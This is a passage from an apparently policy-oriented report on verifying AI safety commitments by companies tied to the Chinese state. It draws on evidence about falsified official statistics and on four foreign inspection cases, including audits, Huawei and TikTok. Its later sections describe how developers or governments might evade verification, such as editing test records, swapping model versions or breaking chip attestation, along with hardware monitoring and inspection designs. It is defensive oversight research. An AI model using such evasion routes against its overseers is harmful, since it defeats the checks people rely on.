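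The gap in death rates was smaller in provinces where safety officials could be promoted only if they met safety targets. Officials there had less reason to do a former colleague a favour, because too many deaths could block their own promotion. This fits the argument that the effect of state ties depends on what officials want.

The study has limits besides the timing of appointments. Fatal accidents are uncommon and vary greatly in size, so a few disasters can change the estimates considerably. The sample includes only listed companies, which leaves out the small private mines where many Chinese workers have died. The study also covers people who had left government for business, so its findings apply more directly to a retired general on OpenAI's board than to a serving official in a golden-share seat, although nobody has tested whether they hold in the United States.

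### State ownership

The evidence on state ownership is mixed. *The Political Economy of Coal Mine Disasters in China* (Wright, 2004) reports that large state-owned mines had far fewer deaths per ton of coal than small township and village mines. State ownership may have had little to do with this, because the large mines also had better machinery, trained workers, and engineers. A private company of the same size might have been just as safe.

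A closer comparison is possible in the United States, where public and private bodies run the same kinds of facilities under the same laws. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, found that publicly owned facilities broke federal clean air and safe drinking water laws significantly more often than private ones, and that regulators were less likely to penalise them when they did.

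Their explanation is that a fine gives a private company's owners a reason to fix the problem, but a fine on a city water company falls on taxpayers or customers, and the city can appeal to politicians instead of paying for new equipment. A regulator who punishes another part of the government also takes a political risk. Neither problem requires corruption, and both could arise at China Mobile or the Technology Innovation Institute, which governments own outright. A fund's 0.39% stake in DeepSeek gives a regulator much less reason to hold back, unless the fund has powerful connections.

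Neither study provides much evidence about voluntary promises, because both concern compliance with laws. But if public owners are harder to punish for breaking a law, they are probably no easier to hold to a pledge that carries no penalty.

### Party organisations

Studies of party organisations mostly report improvement. Dong and Wei (2018), in *党组织在民营企业中的积极作用*, found from survey data that private companies with a party organisation protected employees' rights better. This is consistent with the tasks the Party sets for these organisations.

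*党组织嵌入与民营企业财务违规* (Zheng, Yuan and Deng, 2020) found fewer financial violations at private listed companies with embedded party organisations. *党组织参与治理对国有上市公司盈余管理的影响* (Cheng, Li and Wang, 2020) linked party participation in the governance of state-owned companies to less earnings management, the practice of adjusting accounts to make profits look better. If these findings carried over to AI, a party committee might make a developer's safety reports more honest.

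These findings call for caution because companies that already treat their workers well and keep honest accounts may be more willing to form an active party organisation. They may be more able to as well, since large, established companies have more Party members. The researchers also work in a country where it would be hard to publish a finding that party organisations encourage fraud, so the published studies may not be a fair sample of what researchers have found.

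Recorded violations are also an unreliable measure of conduct, because they include only those a regulator detected and chose to pursue. Suppose, with invented figures, that two groups of companies each commit 100 violations. Regulators record 50 in the group without party organisations but only 30 in the group with them, because they trust those companies more or would rather not embarrass a fellow Party member. The second group would appear to commit 40% fewer violations, although both groups committed the same number. Fisman and Wang found a very similar pattern at politically connected companies, which had fewer reported violations in years without accidents but more worker deaths overall.

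This objection applies less to the labour study, because its data came from a survey of companies rather than regulators' files, though managers have reasons to make their companies look good in a survey. On balance, party organisations may well improve compliance where the Party has given them a clear task and employees can see the results, but neither condition is currently met for pre-release tests for dangerous capabilities.

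### When officials report on themselves

Deaths are a better measure than violations because they are hard to hide, but officials have hidden some. In 2004 the Chinese government began to set ceilings on accidental deaths for each province, and officials whose provinces exceeded them risked their promotions. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) found that the totals provinces then reported in each category of accident were often just below the ceiling and seldom just above it.

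The more likely explanation for this pattern is that officials manipulated the figures, for instance by leaving deaths out, reporting them late or moving them to another category. Safety efforts could explain a little of it, since a province close to its limit might inspect more mines in December, but nobody can control accidents precisely enough to stop at a chosen number. Manipulation also makes it harder to interpret the encouraging finding that connections did less harm where promotions depended on safety. Some of that improvement may have been real, and some may have appeared because officials in those provinces had a new reason to conceal deaths.

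Air pollution figures show the same pattern around a target. Chinese cities earned credit for "blue sky days", when the pollution index was 100 or lower. In *"Effortless Perfection"*, Ghanem and Zhang (2014) analysed the daily figures that cities reported between 2001 and 2010 and found suspicious gaps around that cut-off in about half of the cities.

The clearest measurement of the problem came when the central government took over pollution reporting from local officials. From 2012 it introduced automatic monitors that sent readings directly to Beijing, and cities switched to them on different dates. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu (2022) made 654 comparisons of the pollution reported just before and just after a switch. Reported concentrations of PM10, a type of fine dust, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher.

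The air is unlikely to have become a third dirtier on the day the equipment changed, and because the changes happened on different dates, the weather or the economy is an implausible explanation. If the new readings were accurate, the old ones had shown only about 74% of the true pollution (1 ÷ 1.35). Online searches for face masks and air filters increased after the switch, which suggests that residents had believed the earlier figures and protected themselves too little.

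The study shows that one level of the Chinese state can mislead another for years, even about something plainly visible, though it measures local governments' reporting and does not show that state-tied companies falsify data. A foreign government that accepted Beijing's assurance about a developer's safety tests would have to consider that Beijing itself might have received an overly favorable account. The central government could replace local reports with instruments, and did so because it wanted accurate data.

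### What carries over to AI

The finding that applies best to AI companies is that a clean record is weak evidence if the people keeping it have reason to be lenient. A developer with a former regulator among its managers might pass the Cyberspace Administration's pre-launch assessment more easily than its rivals, just as connected mining companies seem to have passed safety inspections more easily. If the agency published its assessments, researchers could check for this by comparing them with independent tests of the same models. Without those records, outsiders can tell that an approved developer satisfied the regulator, but not how thoroughly the regulator checked.

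The evidence on promotions applies less directly to AI companies. It suggests that Beijing could make state ties safer by holding officials responsible for AI incidents at the companies they oversee, but also that reported incidents would then fall faster than real ones. American officials would be similarly tempted to underreport if their careers depended on the number of reported incidents.

The actual death rates cannot be applied to AI companies. A fatal accident leaves a body and usually a hospital record, but a developer that skips a safety test may leave no trace. Even if the model later causes harm, investigators may not be able to tell whether testing would have prevented it. Researchers also have no agreed definition of a serious AI incident, so two of them could count different numbers of incidents in the same year.

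Even with perfect records, the rarity of serious incidents would make a difference in risk hard to detect. Suppose that a developer without state ties has a 2% chance of a serious incident each year and a state-tied developer has a 5% chance, a ratio of 2.5, in the middle of the range that Fisman and Wang found. If a researcher follows five developers of each kind for five years, the expected totals are 0.5 incidents in the group without state ties and 1.25 in the state-tied group. There is a 44% chance that the state-tied group would have no more incidents than the other, so the researcher would see no sign of the higher risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, the study would need almost 600 company-years of data in each group, or more than a century with five developers.

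Researchers can learn faster by measuring outcomes they can observe in every release, such as how often a model helps with a simulated attack. Concordia AI, which runs a platform that tests models this way, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Such tests yield dozens of observations a year from each company, enough to compare developers with different state ties before anything goes badly wrong. However, they measure only the released model, not how the company decided to release it.

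## How foreign inspectors have gained access to state-influenced companies

To find out how an AI company decided to release a model, a foreign inspector needs access to its test records, minutes and employees. Foreign governments have sought access to Chinese companies to check their accounts, telecoms equipment, handling of personal data and use of imported goods. None of these efforts concerned AI safety, but they faced the same risk that a government with influence over the company would also control what inspectors saw.

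### The legal barriers in China

A Chinese company needs government approval to open its files to a foreign regulator. Under Article 177 of China's Securities Law, in force since March 2020, foreign securities regulators may not investigate or collect evidence in China on their own, and documents about securities business may not leave the country without permission from the Chinese authorities. A broader rule in the Data Security Law of 2021 bars anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement body without official approval. In serious cases, a company that breaks this rule can be fined up to 5 million yuan and lose its business licence.

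In February 2023, the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) and three other agencies issued confidentiality rules for companies that list their shares abroad. Under these rules, a company needs approval before it gives anyone material containing state secrets or the "work secrets" of government agencies. Auditors must store the papers they produce in mainland China on the mainland, and need approval to send them elsewhere. Companies and their auditors must also get Chinese approval before they cooperate with an inspection by an overseas regulator or give the regulator documents.

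The 2023 rules also relaxed the 2009 version, which had required that on-site inspections either be done mainly by Chinese regulators or rely on their results. The new version dropped that requirement and left the arrangements to agreements between governments. Foreign inspection is therefore legal in China if the Chinese government consents.

State secrets are harder to negotiate over because Chinese officials decide what counts as one, and the category includes secrets in science and technology. A foreign inspector who is refused a document on these grounds cannot tell whether the secrecy protects a military programme or hides an embarrassing test result. The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, also covers documents and data "related to national security and interests". In a letter from the Office of Senator Rick Scott (2025), the chairs of two congressional committees argued that this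 law makes state ownership and Party influence national secrets. The law does not name those subjects, but a cautious company might read it that way. In March 2023, before the revision took effect, police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained five of its Chinese employees.

Some of these rules might not apply to a foreign AI safety institute, which is not a securities regulator and may not count as a law enforcement body. The secrecy rules would apply, and the rules on exporting "important data" might too. Those exports require a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration, whose investment fund is behind several golden shares. Inspectors could avoid exporting the raw data by running the tests on the company's own computers in China, but they would still need permission to take their findings out of the country.

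### American inspectors and Chinese auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. It works in more than 50 jurisdictions, but for over a decade Chinese authorities obstructed its access to firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that employees had fabricated sales, later put at more than $300 million. That December the U.S. Congress (2020) passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. Under the act, a company's shares could no longer trade in the United States if foreign authorities prevented the PCAOB from inspecting its auditor for three years in a row, a period Congress later cut to two years. Roughly 200 Chinese companies were at risk of this trading ban.

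The act also mandated disclosures about state embedding that few other laws require. A company whose auditor the PCAOB could not inspect had to name every Communist Party official on its own board or the board of its operating company, disclose government shareholdings, and reproduce any Party charter contained in its articles of association.

But the duty covers only years in which the authorities block inspections, so it largely stopped applying once China granted access. The wording also left a gap, because companies had to report the percentage of their shares owned by governments in the place where they were incorporated, which for Weibo is the Cayman Islands. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, narrowed this gap with rules that require the same information about operating companies in China.

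The American audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), signed an access agreement with Chinese regulators on 26 August 2022. Its *FACT SHEET* (2022) from that day says the agreement promised that the PCAOB would choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting Chinese authorities, and that its staff could see complete audit papers, keep what they needed, and interview anyone involved in an audit.

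China's regulator described the same agreement differently. According to CFO Brew's *The US and China say they’ve reached agreement on audits of Chinese* (2022), the regulator expected the two sides to "communicate and coordinate in advance" on inspections. The law firm Davis Polk noted in *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* that American inspectors would receive documents through the CSRC and that Chinese officials would take part in interviews. Witnesses might well be less candid with a Chinese official in the room.

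The PCAOB tested the agreement before deciding whether China had complied. It sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks that autumn, according to the PCAOB's December *FACT SHEET* (2022). They inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen from the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong, and reviewed eight audits. They deliberately chose audits of the kind China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned companies. They added three audits after the first selection, one because of something a firm disclosed on the first day of fieldwork.

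The inspectors read thousands of pages without redactions. They asked to take away two batches of documents, one halfway through the fieldwork and one at the end, and Chinese authorities met both deadlines. The CSRC produced every witness on the American list. On 15 December 2022 the PCAOB withdrew its finding that China was obstructing it, which removed the immediate threat of delisting.

Both descriptions of the agreement were partly right. The PCAOB chose the audits itself, but then notified the authorities and the firms so that they could arrange the visit. Advance notice does limited harm when the evidence is an audit file, because American standards require auditors to complete the file soon after the audit and forbid them to delete anything from it later. An AI company with a few weeks' notice and no such rule could rerun a test or edit its records.

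The PCAOB found serious deficiencies in all four audits it reviewed at KPMG Huazhen and in three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. In these audits, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its work, though the client's accounts were not necessarily wrong. The PCAOB called the rates unacceptable but similar to those in other countries inspected for the first time. The sample was small and weighted towards risky audits. According to the PCAOB's inspection report (2023), KPMG Huazhen was the principal auditor for 30 companies and had a smaller role in the audits of 77 others. The inspectors reviewed audits of three companies from the first group and one from the second.

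The two firms that the PCAOB inspected in 2022 audited 40% of the US-listed companies with Chinese or Hong Kong auditors, measured by market share. The PCAOB expected its inspections to reach 99% by the end of 2023. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that the second round would cover the audits of about a dozen companies, including NetEase and Tencent Music. In November 2023 the PCAOB fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to PCAOB's *All International Updates*. Most of the total was for failing to stop staff from sharing answers in internal training tests.

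The Chinese government may have kept its most sensitive companies from being inspected. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, citing cost and low trading volumes. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* noted that the first batch selected for inspection included no companies managed by the central government. This is consistent with the PCAOB's statement that it inspected audits of large state-owned companies, because many such companies are owned by provinces and cities.

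American officials disagree about how good the access is now. In a July 2025 letter, the committee chairs complained that the agreement lets the Chinese government control access and withhold some categories of information, though they gave no example of a withheld document. In February 2026, SEC chairman Paul Atkins told senators that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). He called Chinese auditors "one of the main issues" for the new board (Bloomberg Tax, 2026, *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins*).

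Even so, the inspections have continued, and they now take place on the mainland. In October 2026 the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days there and watched his staff work in Shanghai. He also met the head of the CSRC and a vice-minister of finance, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). His was the first visit to the mainland by a PCAOB head since the agreement. According to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026), the American side repeated that it does not lower its standards in China and that cooperation depends on continued full access.

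China has allowed four years of inspections after refusing them for more than a decade, which is a considerable success. The threat behind the agreement was specific and had a deadline, and the PCAOB can revive it in any year by finding that China has obstructed its work. The request was also easier to grant because the Americans were inspecting auditors, a point the Congressional Research Service noted that China emphasized. Accounting firms had already examined the Chinese companies and recorded their findings, so foreign officials did not have to enter the companies themselves. AI developers have no equivalent profession whose files an inspector could request.

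### Britain's Huawei centre

British phone companies began buying equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, in the 2000s. The UK government worried that the equipment might contain a hidden way in for Chinese intelligence, or flaws that anyone could exploit. In 2010 Huawei agreed to open a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where engineers would examine its hardware and software for weaknesses before and after British networks installed them.

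Huawei paid for the centre that inspected it and employed the centre's staff. It also indirectly owned the company that the centre belonged to, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report* (2021). A parliamentary committee criticised this arrangement in 2013, and the government responded by creating an oversight board, chaired by a senior official from its cyber security agency. The engineers held British security clearances, and the agency set their technical priorities. An outside accounting firm checked each year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering. Ernst & Young found no major concern in the audit for the 2020 report, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*.

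The engineers had years to study Huawei's source code, the human-readable text of its programs, which few companies show to any outsider. At first the results were reassuring. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* concluded that the centre's work had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security.

Two years later it could offer "only limited assurance", according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*. Part of the reason was that the engineers could not be sure the source code they studied in Banbury was the code that phone networks were running. Networks run a compiled version, which a machine produces from the source code and people cannot easily read. Huawei's process for producing it was so disorderly that the engineers could not reliably recreate it from the source. An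 AI inspector would have the same difficulty if a company submitted one version of a model for testing and gave the public another.

The board's findings were worse in 2019, when it reported further serious faults in Huawei's engineering but did not attribute them to interference by the Chinese state, according to Li and Soo. In one product the engineers found 70 complete copies of four different versions of the same encryption library, which made it very hard to know whether Huawei had fixed a given flaw everywhere. Converge Digest reported that in 2020 the board disclosed a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use and had seen nothing to give it confidence that Huawei's repair programme would succeed.

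The board's confidence fell between 2016 and 2018, although the engineers kept their access. Huawei's products may have become worse or more complicated, but the board partly credited the oversight process with uncovering the problems. If so, the 2016 report was favourable partly because the engineers had found few of the problems by then. A first favourable report on an AI developer would deserve similar caution.

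The findings also could not show whether any flaws were deliberate, which was the question that worried British politicians most. An engineer can show that a program has a dangerous flaw, but usually not that somebody put it there on purpose, and a competent intelligence service would make a back door look like a mistake. The centre also could not predict what Huawei would do if Beijing gave it an order in a crisis.

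In July 2020 the British government banned the purchase of new Huawei equipment for 5G networks from the end of that year and ordered companies to remove existing equipment by the end of 2027. The immediate cause was new American export controls, which had cut Huawei off from its usual chips. British officials judged that they could no longer vouch for equipment built with replacements. The inspection arrangement ran for a decade without any visible obstruction from Beijing, but it lost much of its purpose because the product changed.

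### TikTok's offer to the American government

TikTok belongs to ByteDance, which has a golden-share investor in one of its Chinese subsidiaries. American officials feared that the Chinese government could use the app to collect data on Americans or to influence what they watched. Between 2021 and 2022 the company negotiated safeguards known as Project Texas with these officials, and in August 2022 it submitted a draft national security agreement of about 90 pages.

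Under TikTok's offer, a new American subsidiary would control American users' data, and the US government would have to approve its directors. Oracle, an American technology company, would store the data, inspect TikTok's source code and build the app from the code it had inspected. Outside auditors would check compliance. If TikTok broke certain terms, the government could have the service shut down in the United States. TikTok said it had spent more than $2 billion on the project.

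In the terms Fearon used for governments, the spending was a sunk cost and the shutdown clause tied the company's hands. No AI developer has offered a government anything comparable to back a safety promise. The officials still rejected the company's offer, mainly because they did not believe they could detect a breach.

The Justice Department later explained this in court. It said that TikTok's source code had about two billion lines and that Oracle had estimated a review would take three years. The code would keep changing in the meantime. Under the agreement, some data on American users would still flow to China, and the managers of the American service would stay in contact with ByteDance's leaders there. The government also believed it lacked the resources to monitor an arrangement of this size.

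Officials had particular reason to distrust ByteDance's promises about data. In December 2022, four months after submitting the draft, the company admitted that employees had obtained the TikTok data of American journalists while trying to find the source of leaks. It dismissed four people, two of them in China. ByteDance's own investigation established what had happened, but it began after a press report, which makes it weaker evidence that the company's internal controls worked.

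TikTok replied that the safeguards should be judged together. For example, a reviewer who missed something in the code might still catch the resulting flow of data at Oracle's servers. A former Justice Department lawyer with experience of such agreements testified for the company that the plan would have worked. Neither side could prove its case, because the government never let the full arrangement run under its supervision.

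In April 2024 Congress passed a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see it banned. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland* on 17 January 2025. The justices relied on the risk to the data of about 170 million American users, not on the fear of manipulated content. They assumed that the law affected free speech and applied a test that does not require the government to choose the mildest effective remedy. The ruling therefore left open whether Project Texas would have protected users. It established that officials had reasonable grounds to reject the project and that courts would give considerable weight to their judgment on national security.

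President Trump postponed enforcement of the 2024 law several times while negotiators looked for a buyer. The sale also needed Beijing's agreement, because China had placed recommendation algorithms like TikTok's under export control in 2020. In January 2026 a joint venture took over the American app. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and Abu Dhabi's MGX hold 15% each. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just below the 20% at which the law treats a company as foreign-controlled. ByteDance's existing investors hold most of the rest. Americans hold a majority on the venture's seven-member board. The venture licenses the recommendation algorithm from ByteDance and is to retrain it on American data.

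The technical checks on TikTok's US business look much like those the US government had rejected. Oracle stores the data and reviews the code, as it would have under Project Texas, but it now also owns 15% of the business it inspects, which makes it formally less independent. The change in ownership is a real improvement in that ByteDance has less power to order a breach, but the two billion lines of code are still as hard to review. Abu Dhabi's government may now also have some influence over the company through the investor MGX.

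### Checking how China uses American exports

The United States allows some sensitive goods to go to China only for a stated buyer and purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, may send officers to visit a buyer before it receives the goods, to confirm that it is genuine, or afterwards, to check where the goods are and what the buyer has done with them.

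These visits need the cooperation of China's Ministry of Commerce, under a 2004 understanding. The ministry arranges the visits and its officials go along, so if it does nothing, no visit happens, even if the company would welcome one. For some licences, the exporter must also have the Chinese buyer get an end-user statement from the ministry, according to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*.

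For over two years before October 2022, China's Ministry of Commerce allowed no end-use checks by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS then changed its policy. If the Chinese government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS would put the company on a public list of buyers it could not verify. After another 60 days, it could move the company to the Entity List, which cuts it off from most American technology. In the following year BIS completed more than 130 checks in China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). Delays had previously had no consequences for the ministry, but under the new policy each one put a particular Chinese company at risk and gave that company a strong reason to complain to the ministry.

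The end of China's strict Covid controls may also have helped the checks resume. The period without checks largely coincided with those controls, which ended in December 2022, two months after the new policy began. The Star's *Senior US official praises China’s cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024) reports a senior American official's view that the Chinese authorities had become more helpful since the lockdowns ended. The policy's threat and the reopening came too close together to separate their effects with confidence.

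Better access did not lead to thorough inspection. In U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), the department's internal auditors counted 642 checks on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong between the fiscal years 2020 and 2024. There were about 9.35 million exports in that time. The auditors describe the coverage as less than 1%, which is generous, since it comes to about one export in 14,600. (The total includes 230 checks from 2020 to 2022, when the ministry was allowing none for most of the period. The figures cover Hong Kong as well as the mainland, and count exports selected for a check whether or not an officer carried it out.)

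Of the 642 checks, 99 were still open in the bureau's records when the auditors looked. Officers had never carried out 23 of these, which concerned goods worth $1.75 million. The other 76 had missed the deadlines for review, and half of those had been open for more than a year. As a result, staff had failed to open investigations in five cases and had failed to put Chinese buyers on a watch list in thirteen. The bureau's managers did not know this until the auditors told them. Their computer system could not send reminders, so supervisors had to look up each case by hand.

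BIS lost track of its own requests, even though it had obtained the threat it needed and the ministry was cooperating. The audit does not attribute the backlog to Chinese obstruction. A government that won the right to inspect AI developers could waste it in the same way, especially since fewer people can evaluate a frontier model than can check a serial number.

These checks became more relevant to AI in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began to consider licences for some advanced computing chips case by case for buyers in China. An officer in a Chinese data centre could confirm that the chips were there and belonged to the right company, but could not tell from looking at them whether the company had used them to train a model, or whether anyone had tested that model for dangerous capabilities.

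### Comparing the four

| | Audit firms | Huawei centre | TikTok | Export checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | Loss of US stock listings | Loss of British contracts | Ban or forced sale | Loss of American technology |
| Chinese state's consent | Required, and given in 2022 | No formal role known | Not needed for the safeguards, needed for the sale | Required for each visit |
| What inspectors could examine | Complete audit files and staff | Source code and equipment | Source code and data flows, as proposed | The goods and how the buyer used them |
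| Inspectors' independence | US staff, with Chinese officials present at interviews | Huawei employees under a British board | Oracle, first a contractor and now a part-owner | US officers, with Chinese officials along |
| Outcome | Continuing access, serious deficiencies found | Faults found, limited assurance | Safeguards rejected, ownership changed | More visits, poor follow-up |

Every host company stood to lose something valuable by refusing access. The evidence that this mattered is strongest for the audit firms, because the Chinese authorities had refused access for years before the pandemic and gave way within two years of the act. The export checks point the same way, though Covid makes that evidence less certain. Visitors with nothing to offer or threaten have gained less access. *The Uninvited Inspectors* (王, 2026), published in Chinese state media, reports that a delegation from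 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, toured Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou in 2026 but could not get meetings with some leading technology companies. The commission had recently called for tighter controls on exports to China, so the companies also had a political reason to decline.

Officials had leverage over TikTok because it faced losing its entire American business. It offered more than any of the other companies, but this was not enough because officials could not see how they would check its compliance. The audit inspectors had a much smaller task. They wanted to know whether an accountant had collected enough evidence, and they could find out by reading a closed file. Access lasted in the cases where inspectors had a narrow question and could answer it from an existing record.

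Whether inspectors needed Beijing's consent depended largely on where the evidence was. Huawei brought its code to Oxfordshire and TikTok put its data on American servers, which avoided most of the Chinese legal barriers. An AI developer could do the same with a copy of its model, and developers that publish their weights have already done so. But inspecting a product reveals little about the company's decisions. To find out whether managers ignored a bad test result, inspectors would need documents and witnesses in China. Only one of the four arrangements supplied both, and it did so through a Chinese regulator.

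The inspectors' formal independence was a poor predictor of their usefulness. Huawei paid the engineers in Banbury, and they produced the most damaging technical findings of the four cases. The export officers worked for the American government, and their bureau left checks undone for years. The Banbury engineers had a board that published its conclusions every year and outside accountants who looked for interference, whereas nobody examined the export bureau's files until the auditors arrived. This suggests that somebody needs to check inspectors' work, whoever employs them, but not that company-paid inspectors are a good idea in general.

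Most of the leverage in these cases would not work on the newer Chinese AI developers. Alibaba and Baidu are listed in New York, so American regulators can threaten to delist them, though an audit file is unlikely to contain a model's safety tests. Regulators cannot make that threat against Zhipu and MiniMax, which are listed in Hong Kong, or against DeepSeek. American officials could make access a condition of chip licences, but Beijing might choose to forgo the chips, as its large state companies gave up their New York listings.

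Four cases cannot prove that any of these conditions produces access. Several conditions changed together in each case, and the inspectors always came from a rich country with a market that Chinese companies wanted. The cases are also known because negotiations got far enough to leave a public record, so requests that Beijing turned down in private would be missing, including perhaps some backed by strong leverage. There are also few examples of Chinese inspectors gaining access to American companies. Microsoft began letting Chinese officials study the Windows source code in 2003 because it wanted to sell to their government, but no Chinese inspector is known to have examined an American AI developer's records.

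## Designing verification when company and state are not independent

If a regulator has a golden share in a company, its endorsement of the company's safety report adds little, because the same people may have influenced both. To guard against this, a verifier can treat an embedded company and its government as a single party, and count evidence as independent only if the two could not alter it without outside help. A test report that the company wrote and a ministry endorsed is then one piece of evidence. A sealed copy that a foreign verifier has held since the day of the test counts separately, because the company and the ministry can no longer change it.

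Some specialists already plan for opponents of this kind. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that governments play a major role in AI development and that well-resourced states will try to cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers cases in which a government coordinates chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users against the verifier. It notes that such coordination rules out many of the usual ways of gaining assurance, which involve trusting at least one of those companies.

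The rule will sometimes be too strict. When Anthropic publicly contradicted the US government in June 2026, its statement was evidence about what officials had done, and a verifier who treated the company and the government as one party would have undervalued it. But if the rule allowed exceptions, the US and Chinese governments would each claim them for their own companies. Under the rule, a verifier still considers what the company and its government report, because those reports are what the verifier is checking.

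### How much there is to verify

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that what a party declares is true and checking that it has left nothing out. Finding omissions is much harder, but most proposals require it because they aim to limit or halt AI development. For example, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Such a ban achieves little if a country can train models in a secret data centre.

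A promise to test models is easier to check. Baker and colleagues point out that if a rule only requires someone to run a computation, the verifier needs proof only that the computation took place as described. A company that promised to test each model before release could prove that it ran the agreed tests on that model before that date, without accounting for its data centres' other activity. A promise to hold back a dangerous model is harder to check, because a company or its government could use the model internally without announcing it.

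The same paper proposes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle establish compliance by itself. Three use hardware: security features inside AI chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The layers are meant to be largely independent of one another, but state embedding puts that independence in doubt.

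### Declarations of chips and data centres

A large AI model needs thousands of specialised chips. A country could declare where its chips are, and inspectors could visit, count them and install cameras to check that they stay there. Scher and Thiergart judge that this could begin immediately if governments allowed the visits.

Chip makers' records provide a check on the declaration. Only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). Verifiers could therefore track new chips from the factory. Existing chips are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but it identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total.

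Under the design rule, the value of a manufacturer's records depends on where the manufacturer is based. TSMC's sales figures are independent of a Chinese developer and its government, but those of China's state-owned SMIC are not. Beijing could raise the same objection to the records of American chip designers and cloud companies.

An inspector can count chips even if employees cannot speak freely. Employees matter more if a country has left a building off its declaration. When a company has promised to run tests, though, the declaration mainly lists the machines the company says it used.

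### Monitoring the hardware

Chips with the right security features could sign a certificate recording which code and data produced a result. A verifier could then confirm that a company had run a particular test on a particular model without seeing the model itself. Developers have already built a limited version. These certificates would give the most precise evidence of any method, but the verifier has to trust the chip.

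That trust is hard to justify at present. According to Baker and colleagues, researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and manufacturers usually cannot fix such flaws in hardware they have already sold. Replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The verifier may also distrust the chip's designer. If the chip was designed in the country under inspection, its certificate is not independent evidence, because that country's government might be able to influence the design.

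Separate devices avoid part of this problem, because both sides could design them jointly and take apart a random sample of them. A network tap would record some of the data passing between chips and flag activity that did not match the company's declaration. A power meter would show whether the data centre used more electricity than the declared work should have needed. If that work should have used 70 units and the data centre used 100, the company would have to explain the other 30. The verifier could also rerun randomly chosen pieces of the declared work on a small computing cluster that both sides had secured.

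These measurements have wide margins of error, so they suit rules about very large computations better than rules about a safety test, which may use little computing power. Rerunning part of the test is a more useful way to check it. Many of the devices needed for verification do not exist yet or have never faced a serious attempt to defeat them, and the specific research problems had received little attention by early 2025. The paper identifies one set of grants worth $4.1 million in 2024, with a further $2–10 million expected the next year.

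Hardware monitoring depends less on staff than the other methods do, but it still depends on them somewhat, because tampering usually takes several people and one of them might report it. If the state can keep those people quiet, the hardware evidence becomes less reliable too.

### Inspections

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. Inspectors at a developer would interview staff, read documents and training records, and perhaps review code. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, although it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, designed to catch active deception, are not yet feasible.

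Two older systems suggest how to make inspections more informative. Since 1978 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites this as a precedent for placing auditors inside AI companies. A company can prepare a convincing performance for a two-day visit but would struggle to keep it up for a year. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member state demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No government has ever demanded one, so nobody knows whether a powerful state would comply.

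Inspectors' own observations are independent evidence, but the company's files are independent only if a copy left its control before anyone had a reason to change them. Scher mentions a signed ledger of a company's software code, which inspectors could later compare with the code they find. Test results could be handled similarly if the company sent the verifier a fingerprint of each file on the day of the test. A fingerprint is a short code, calculated from the file, that changes if anyone edits the file but reveals nothing about its contents. A later match would show that the company had not rewritten the report since, though it could have falsified the report before sending the fingerprint.

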